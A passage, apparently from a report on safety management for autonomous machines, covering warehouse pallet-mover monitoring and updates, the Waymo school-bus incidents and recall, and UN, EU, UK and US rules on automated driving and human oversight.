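The control room follows the movers over a radio network that sometimes fails, so the SMS has to state how long an interruption is acceptable and what the movers do if it lasts longer. The warehouse might accept a gap of three seconds, in which a mover travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers 4.5 metres, because the mover's own sensors continue to protect people. After that the mover would slow down, and after ten seconds it would drive to the nearest storage bay, or stop where it is if the route crosses a walkway.

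When a mover loses its link and stops, somebody has to go and recover it. If the link comes back first, the mover should stay where it is until a person releases it, because a worker may be leaning over it to see what is wrong. The map from the trials shows where reception is poor. If one of those places is beside a fire exit, movers will keep stopping there, so the warehouse should improve the reception or close that route to them.

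### Updates and the people who work around them

The manufacturer can change the movers overnight by sending them new software. New data, such as a different map, a changed setting or a recognition model trained on more examples, can change their behaviour just as much. McDermid and Parsons therefore include both software and data in update management.

Suppose an update makes the movers drive behind a person standing at a shelf, where they used to wait. This may work well in general, but a worker who is used to the old behaviour may step back without looking. The warehouse could handle the update like this:

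- One mover runs the new version on a test ground away from normal work.
- Supervisors show every shift what has changed, and a sign at each entrance gives the date and a one-line description.
- Anyone returning from leave sees the demonstration before entering the aisles.
- The warehouse then switches all six movers to the new version together, at reduced speed for the first week, and keeps the old version ready.

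Switching movers to a new version one at a time would limit the damage from a bad update, but people would have to work out which version an approaching mover was running. A warehouse with a large fleet may have to do it this way anyway. An urgent safety fix can't wait until everybody has returned from leave, so the warehouse might install it immediately and keep people out of the affected aisles until they have been briefed.

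Training has to cover misuse as well. McDermid and Parsons expect some people will forget to isolate a machine and others may "play chicken" with it. They also recommend retraining and support for staff who feel threatened by a machine doing work they used to do. This is partly a safety measure, since the warehouse depends on these staff to report problems.

### After an accident, and at the end

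If a mover hits someone, staff isolate it and help the injured person. They also have to save the records, including the software version, the settings and the state of nearby doors and other movers, before the system overwrites them. The incident procedure names who does this, who calls the manufacturer and what equipment can lift a loaded mover. Until investigators know the cause, the warehouse can keep the other movers out of that part of the building.

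Years later, the warehouse replaces the movers with a newer model. The two models will probably share the aisles for a while and may have different braking distances, so the safety staff have to assess that period separately. The staff permanently isolate each retired mover, delete it from the control system and remove any markings that no longer apply. If the old movers also had a safety function, such as reporting smoke, the warehouse has to replace that function before withdrawing them.

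### Choosing an indicator and a threshold

The monitoring procedure tracks safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds in operation. For example, the warehouse's safety case might claim that a mover almost always stops at least half a metre from a person. Injuries are too rare to reveal a change quickly, so the warehouse can instead count late stops, in which a mover stops closer than that. It also has to count encounters between movers and people, because a busy week will produce more late stops even if the movers work as well as before.

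The trials had two late stops per 10,000 encounters, which is acceptable under the safety case. The fleet has 5,000 encounters a week, so one late stop a week is normal. Some weeks will have two or three by chance. If late stops occur independently, the warehouse can calculate how often each threshold would raise an alarm.

| Late stops in a week that raise an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Chance of an alarm each week if the true rate triples |
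|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 4 weeks | 80% |
| 3 or more | 12 weeks | 58% |
| 4 or more | 1 year | 35% |
| 5 or more | 5 years | 18% |

A threshold of four gives about one false alarm a year, which is rare enough that staff will probably take each alarm seriously. But if the rate of late stops triples, the alarm will take nearly three weeks on average to go off. By then the movers will have had about 14,000 encounters and eight or nine late stops. A lower threshold would trigger the alarm sooner, but if it also caused a false alarm every month, people might stop responding.

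Managers should decide on the response in advance, because when a problem occurs they will be under pressure to keep the pallets moving. After four late stops, the shift supervisor might immediately halve the speed of every mover while the safety staff study the recordings. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, so it is likely to help even before anyone knows the cause. A single serious event should be enough to trigger a response. If a mover touches a person, all the movers with the same software could stop until somebody has reviewed the event.

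A mover that fails to detect a person will record neither an encounter nor a late stop. The indicator could therefore look excellent while the danger grows, unless the warehouse checks it against an independent source, such as fixed cameras at the crossings.

### Waymo's cars and the school buses

Cameras of this kind played a large part in the longest public test of monitoring and updates so far. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children, which is illegal in every US state.

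Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

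The first event that Waymo traced to this fault happened on 22 September, and the company's field monitoring found it. On the same day in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and past its other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

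In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in such events and found the fault. On 30 October, its Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and all the cars had it by 17 November. In the eight weeks between the first known event and that date, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, but the cars already had the new software, so the recall mostly put the defect on record. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations but no collisions to the fault.

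The violations continued in Austin, Texas, where the school district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who passed them illegally. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's lawyer wrote on 20 November that there had been five violations since Waymo announced the fix on 5 November. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5.20 to 9.30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and declined.

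In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the district's count to 24. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reported that children were visible in seven of the first 22 videos.

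The January violation had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent remote assistance the query "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. No change to the cars' priorities would have prevented this. The remedy would have to involve the agent's training, the picture on the agent's screen, or a rule that the car remains stopped while its own sensors detect a stop arm.

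The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026 and later added an incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. NHTSA's inquiry into the fix followed in November and covers 2,895 vehicles.

Most of the Waymo school bus incidents NHTSA identified came after the software fix, but the fix may still have made them less frequent. Suppose NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix was complete and 30 in the 50 weeks after it. The weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to 0.6. The real numbers are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA's filing treats the total as confidential. Even if the rate fell, the recall was supposed to correct the behaviour, so any repetition suggests that Waymo had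 missed a cause.

Part of the problem may predate the August release. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Austin's count begins with the first week of classes in August. If some of these violations happened before the new release reached the cars, the release cannot have caused them, and undoing its effects would not have been enough to fix the problem.

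### Whether monitoring can replace stepping in

In each of these incidents, monitoring came too late to affect what the car did. The car's ability to detect and avoid people, which Waymo says kept working throughout, protected the children, along with their own caution, the bus drivers' caution, and perhaps some luck. Updates can make the same error less likely to recur, but in a large fleet it may recur within days, before an update is ready.

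The organisation can act much faster if it restricts the system before it has a repair. In another case, seven Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving the next day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company began updating the software on 16 June and returned to the freeways from 25 June. A company can also lift a restriction too early. Waymo had already restricted freeway driving in April after similar events in Phoenix, and it lifted that restriction before the May events, once it had improved how the cars responded to closures.

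In the school bus case, the district's proposal would have kept Waymo off the streets for more than eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours. There were less disruptive options. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, mentions putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking apps to route them away from buses. Koopman also asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stand down, and whether people outside the company should have a say. NHTSA had already asked about the criteria in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which requested Waymo's procedures for grounding the fleet or restricting where it operates.

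In its defence, Waymo said its cars behave better around school buses than people do. Its chief safety officer told reporters that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Koopman estimates that their record is worse than human drivers', perhaps by a factor of ten. Settling this would require the number of encounters for both groups. NHTSA asked Waymo for its figure, and the Austin district has issued more than 7,000 citations to vehicles of all kinds, but nobody appears to know how often human drivers there meet a stopped bus.

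The district's police noted that about 98% of the people they cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo's cars kept receiving them. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because a fleet meets far more buses than any one person. But the cars share the same software, so a company can in principle correct all of them after a single mistake. This is the main advantage of updates over training drivers one by one, and Waymo took months to use it in Austin.

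A better threshold might have shortened the delay. Waymo could have treated one confirmed case of a car passing a school bus with children nearby like contact between a pallet mover and a person, and kept its cars away from school buses until it understood the cause. The restriction could then have begun in September, without waiting for more violations to prove a trend.

### Paperwork and other people's data

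Waymo had field monitoring, two safety committees and a procedure for urgent fixes, and by its own account all of them worked. This is relevant to a common objection that safety management systems can turn into paperwork. For the five areas alone, McDermid and Parsons list 30 documents, procedures and other items. A warehouse with six pallet movers might spend more time keeping these up to date than watching the movers, and an auditor who only checks that each document exists would find nothing wrong.

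The site can guard against this by testing what people do. A manager could ask a technician, without warning, to isolate a mover, or switch off the radio network for a minute and see where the movers stop. If workers on a shift can't say what the last update changed, the briefing failed, even if they all signed the attendance sheet. The warehouse can also drop documents that have never affected a decision. A small site does not need separate agreements for things that one contract with the manufacturer could cover.

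That contract matters because the warehouse is responsible for safety on its floor while the manufacturer holds much of the data. The warehouse can count late stops, but only the manufacturer may be able to tell whether a dirty lens or a new recognition model caused them. McDermid and Parsons accept that the regular safety report may require the manufacturer's data, and want agreements on sharing it in place before an accident. Afterwards, the manufacturer may have legal reasons to say little.

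HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) proposes that the manufacturer of an automated vehicle submit a safety case for the system and the operator of the service submit another for its deployment. This makes clear who is responsible for what, but the operator's case still depends on claims the operator can't check. If an update invalidates one of those claims, the operator will find out only if the manufacturer reports it or the indicators change.

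Waymo does not face this problem internally because it builds, owns and runs its cars, but people outside the company do. The Austin district had its own cameras, so it could challenge Waymo's assurance that the fault was fixed. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on someone happening to see a violation. A warehouse can also make its own checks by putting a few cameras at its crossings, although they will show only that something has changed, not why.

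### Do safety management systems reduce accidents?

Regulators began to require safety management systems without strong evidence that they prevent accidents. These systems became mandatory in international shipping in 1998, and the International Civil Aviation Organization published its first manual on them in 2006. When a whole industry adopts them within a few years, few organisations without one remain for comparison, and accident rates may have been falling anyway.

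A single site usually has too few accidents for managers to tell whether its safety management system (SMS) works. Suppose the warehouse averages two injuries a year. Even if its new SMS changes nothing, there is a 41% chance of one injury or none the next year, and managers could easily mistake that drop for success.

Reviews of research on safety management systems are cautiously favourable. *The effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions* (Robson et al., 2007) reports mostly positive results in workplaces but concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend for or against such systems. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems* (Thomas, 2012), written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, found few good studies. Some reported lower accident rates in organisations with certified systems, but researchers did not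 agree on which components were responsible. Organisations that seek certification may also have been more careful to begin with.

Both reviews predate commercial robotaxi services, and McDermid and Parsons present SODA without accident data. Accident investigations offer some support. After the 2018 crash, the NTSB found weaknesses in all four components of an SMS at Uber's test group. But investigators look for such weaknesses after an accident and seldom visit companies that have the same weaknesses but haven't had an accident. A company with 40 warehouses could produce better evidence by introducing the changes at ten randomly chosen sites every three months. It could use fixed cameras to record late stops per encounter and compare sites with and without the changes.

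## What regulators require and can check

There is little evidence that safety management systems prevent accidents, but regulators increasingly rely on them because nobody can test a driverless car in every situation it will meet. An inspector can check a headlamp against a fixed standard in a few minutes, but driving software that does well on the inspector's route may do badly at roadworks elsewhere, and the next update can change how it performs in both places.

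### Four sources of evidence

Authorities combine several kinds of evidence. When a company seeks approval for a driverless shuttle, for example, the authority audits the company to see whether it looks for hazards and acts on what it finds. The authority also reviews the safety case and runs some tests of its own. After approval, it receives reports of crashes and other events on the road.

An audit can show that the company investigates near misses, but not that the shuttle detects cyclists at dusk. The safety case should cover cyclist detection, but the company wrote it. The authority runs its own independent tests, but only a few, and it receives the reports only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

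A few successful tests are weak evidence that the shuttle is safe. If it fails to stop for one cyclist in 100, it has a 55% chance of passing 60 independent tests. The authority would need 299 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and those tests would cover only one situation.

The authority learns more from its tests if it uses them to check the company's evidence. Suppose the company's simulator predicts that the shuttle will stop 3 metres short of the cyclist, and on the track it stops 1 metre short. The shuttle passes the test, but the authority has a reason to doubt thousands of other simulated results.

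### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. The two share a technical foundation but differ in legal force, and both apply to driverless cars and to cars that need a driver as a backup. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, describe five main duties.

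| Duty | What the manufacturer must do | What the authority gains |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manage safety from development to operation | An organisation to audit |
| Safety case | Argue, with evidence, that no unreasonable risk remains | Claims to challenge |
| Test credibility | Show that simulations, track tests and road tests are reliable | Grounds to accept or reject results |
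| Data storage | Record safety-related data in the vehicle's system | Evidence after a crash |
| Monitoring and reporting | Track performance on the road and report certain events | A check on the safety case |

Access to the recorded data makes an authority less dependent on the company's account, which can be incomplete. Cruise's first written reports, for example, left out the dragging of the pedestrian. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the draft guidance requires the data to be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, whether it is stored in the vehicle or elsewhere.

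Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation that commented on the draft, describes several levels of reporting: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on wider trends. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected to the reporting thresholds because "medical attention" could include somebody who gets a bandage from a pharmacy, and a car may need towing after a trivial knock to a sensor. These are fair criticisms of the thresholds as measures of severity, but a knock that disables a driverless car may still be worth reporting.

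The guidance still only partly covers cars that stop in bad places. Under a July revision, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a fallback counts as failed if the car does not reach a safe state in the way the safety case describes. The revision removed the text about the chosen stopping place, and the drafters postponed the case of a stationary car that contributes to a collision because of where it stopped.

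The audit also risks becoming a check of paperwork. An earlier draft of the guidance expected companies to actively develop and maintain competence through structured training. A July proposal focused instead on "the existence and maintenance" of training plans. Another proposal dropped the word "effective" from a passage about communication channels. These changes make the auditor's job clearer, but a company can have a training plan and still have untrained staff. Uber's test group had no safety plan, so it would have failed even the weaker check, but a better organised company with the same habits might pass.

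In September 2026 the UK sent the drafting group a list of inconsistencies, including requirements with no specific provision for assessing them and assessments with no corresponding requirement.

### Legal force

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July 2026 started a six-month objection period. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 vehicle agreement object. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January 2027, but UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month of the June vote.

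Under the 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea, an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other members recognise the approval (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers don't have to repeat the process in every country, but the least demanding authority could set the standard for the rest. This is a larger concern with a safety case than with a headlamp, because competent reviewers can disagree about whether a safety case's argument is convincing. The UN has set up a workshop, due to run until November 2028, where countries can compare how they apply the rules.

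Regulation 26 belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. The June vote established it, but each country decides whether and how to put it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country is expected to begin that process and to give its reasons in writing if it cannot adopt the text. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy it into federal law.

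GlobalAutoRegs reports that China published a mandatory standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. In January, China's delegate had told the drafting group that the national rules would build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

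### Whether the rules need a pass mark

The UN rules require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but they set no numerical performance requirement. Consumer Reports and the carmakers' alliance both objected to this in the draft. Consumer Reports argued that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It feared that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if a country adopted them without independent assessment. The alliance complained that the draft did not define the human baseline or state how much validation is "sufficient".

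The alliance had the opposite complaint about the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause" collisions. It considered this absolute rule unachievable because sensors can be blocked, road users are unpredictable and vehicles cannot stop instantly. It proposed requiring the absence of unreasonable risk instead, which is more realistic but harder to measure.

The drafters deliberately made the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as the group's Japanese co-chair explained in March. The proposed guidance uses the careful driver as a general, technology-neutral point of comparison. Manufacturers have to explain how they apply it, taking national differences into account, and the guidance does not presume that any one method is better than the others.

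An authority that required a fatality rate below the human average would have to wait for hundreds of millions of miles of driving before it could grant the first approval. This delay is a good argument against judging safety by one overall number. A fixed set of tests has a different drawback, since developers can tune a system to pass it.

That argument is weaker against requiring minimum results in particular situations. A rule could require a car to stop for a school bus in all of 300 varied tests, as well as requiring a convincing safety case. A failure would show that the car is not ready, even though 300 passes would not prove it safe. The rule would also leave authorities less room to disagree.

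Driving data could help regulators monitor systems after approval. The European Commission presented the drafting group with an analysis of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes involving human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A threshold that catches 80% of crashes and flags 20% of normal trips would be consistent with that score. If one trip in 100,000 ended in a crash, such a threshold would flag about 25,000 normal trips for every crash it caught. Following distance is therefore more useful for detecting a change across a fleet than for judging a single event.

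A second phase of UN work is due to produce proposals by January 2029. One topic is what a car should do when expected remote support does not arrive, as happened in the San Francisco power cut. Another is "end-to-end" driving, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan warns in its paper that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the root cause of an accident.

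The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage their AI, partly to avoid a new approval for each model update. That would save authorities a lot of work. But an ordinary software release caused Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses, so even a company with good procedures needs safety evidence for each version.

### Europe and Britain

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the EU's approval procedure for fully automated vehicles. It suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative target, but allows manufacturers to justify another measure. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than three and a half years for a fleet of 1,500 vehicles each driving 15 hours a day.

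The EU also limits how many people a mistake can affect, by letting manufacturers that use the scheme for driverless vehicles register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. In March 2026 an amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), made unlimited numbers possible only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and returns to its user.

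An authority can be much more specific when the task is narrow, as in the parking rules. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its direction of travel. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. The tests place the smallest detectable road user behind a curve, on a ramp and in the middle of a parking space.

The tests also check that a person can override the car from outside. The override is useful if the car heads for the wrong exit, but it would seldom prevent a collision. At 30 km/h the car covers about 23 metres in the 2.72 seconds that drivers in the takeover experiments needed on average. The rules therefore require the car to avoid collisions itself and treat the override as an addition.

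Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. The government can authorise a vehicle that drives safely and legally in this way. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, then answers for how the vehicle drives, and journeys without a responsible person on board need a licensed operator.

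The Act also makes it an offence for these companies to withhold safety-relevant information or give false information. An authority that reviews safety cases depends on what the company discloses. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. Much of this still needs secondary legislation. Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, expects the UN rules to inform the technical requirements for approval, while the Act adds licensing and the supervision of vehicles in use.

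### The United States

In the United States, nobody has to approve a car's driving software before release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover areas such as brakes and crash protection but do not include a driving test. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect after release and seek a recall, as it did with the school buses.

In a notice, NHTSA has asked for approval to continue its crash-reporting requirement for three more years in a streamlined form. Consumer Reports wants the crash reports to include the distance driven. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026), a comparison of five jurisdictions, lists requirements on software updates in the EU, China and Japan but none at the federal level in the United States.

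On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on new guidance, scheduled to last a year. The proposed chapters include safety management systems, safety cases, remote assistance, emergency responders, work zones and behaviour after a crash. These topics cover many of the failures of recent years, but the guidance will be voluntary.

NHTSA has more influence when a vehicle needs an exemption from the standards, because it can attach conditions such as extra reporting. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals. In August 2025 NHTSA exempted it for research and demonstrations, and ended an inquiry into the company's earlier claim that the vehicle met the standards. Commercial use requires a different kind of exemption, which the law limits to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. A robotaxi converted from an ordinary car keeps its steering wheel and needs no exemption, so a vehicle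 can face more federal scrutiny for unusual controls than for unproven software.

### California and Texas

States regulate how vehicles operate on their roads, and California has the more detailed rules. Its Department of Motor Vehicles published a proposal in April 2025 and revised it after written comments and a public hearing, according to the department's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds and clear their cars from a designated area within two minutes. Police can issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

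Unlike the careful-driver benchmark, both time limits are easy to check. An official can test the first at any hour by making a phone call and timing the response. But a drill with one car would not show whether a company can meet the limits when hundreds of its cars need help at once. To find that out, the state would need to test a large part of the fleet or examine records from a real emergency.

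Texas relies more on companies' own statements. A 2025 law requires a company to get state authorisation before it carries passengers or goods commercially without a driver. The company must state, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. It must also give emergency responders a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The state can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

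Relying on companies' statements is quick and cheap, and the power to suspend gives companies a reason to be careful. But the state depends mainly on events on the road to find out whether the statements are true. Texas law also bars cities and other local bodies from regulating automated vehicles, so the school district in Austin could film Waymo's cars and ask the company to stay away during school runs, but could not order it to.

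### Machines that keep learning

Factory machines raise a related problem if their safety functions can change after installation. The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, calls this "self-evolving behaviour". An example would be a camera system that stops a robot when it detects a person and keeps updating its recognition model with images from the factory.

If such a system uses machine learning to perform a safety function, an independent organisation, known as a notified body, must take part in the assessment. The requirement covers only safety functions that use machine learning, so a learned controller that chooses how to grip a box is exempt if a separate, conventional monitor keeps people safe. This gives manufacturers another reason to use runtime assurance.

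The regulation also limits what the machine may learn. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The control system must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and this data must remain available for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times.

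For the camera system, this might allow learning that makes it recognise people in new uniforms, but not learning that shortens the protective distance. However, one change can have both allowed and prohibited effects. For example, a model that gets better at ignoring cardboard boxes may also start to ignore a worker carrying one. The notified body examines the system before sale, so it has to judge the limits on learning as well as the current model. Freezing the model and assessing each new version separately would be easier to verify, though the machine would adapt more slowly. The UN's driving rules seem to take this stricter approach. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a legal summary from Mondaq, lists a prohibition on self-modifying AI among their requirements.

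### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Some laws still require that a person be able to step in. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

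A stop button on a pallet mover would satisfy this wording without protecting a worker half a metre away. In a car on a motorway, the button could only start a fallback, and the car would have to reach a safe state on its own.

Article 14 applies directly to fewer of these machines than its wording suggests. It does not apply directly to vehicles and aircraft with their own approval laws, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The article originally applied directly to machinery. Under the political agreement behind the 2026 amendments, machinery also moves to an indirect arrangement, in which the Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery rules. The amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 will still apply directly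 to some systems around these machines, such as AI safety components used to manage road traffic.

The underlying conflict remains, because the Commission has to decide what oversight means when it writes those rules. It could read oversight as control over design and deployment. Article 14 partly supports this reading, because it requires oversight that suits the risk, the level of autonomy and the context, and allows measures that the provider builds into the system before sale. People would then exercise oversight by choosing the operating conditions, setting the limits that a monitor enforces and deciding when to withdraw a fleet.

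However, the article also requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use, so decisions made before release are not enough. Someone has to watch for signs that those decisions were wrong and have the power to respond. Waymo's safety committee did this when it restricted freeway driving after cars entered construction lanes.

The Machinery Regulation is more explicit about the limits of intervention. It allows an emergency stop to back up other safeguards but not replace them, and does not require one where it would not reduce the risk. It also provides for a supervisor of autonomous mobile machines, who can remotely receive information from a machine, stop or restart it, or send it to a safe position. A person can realistically do this for a pallet mover, but the mover's own safety functions still have to prevent a collision in the next half-second.

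Future rules could make the same distinction by stating how quickly each kind of intervention has to work. If a rule required a company to be able to withdraw its fleet within an hour, for example, the company could practise doing so and the authority could test it. A general duty to keep a person "in control" could lead a company to put someone in front of a screen with a stop button they have no realistic chance of using in time. As at Uber, that person might then take much of the blame for a crash that the company should have prevented.
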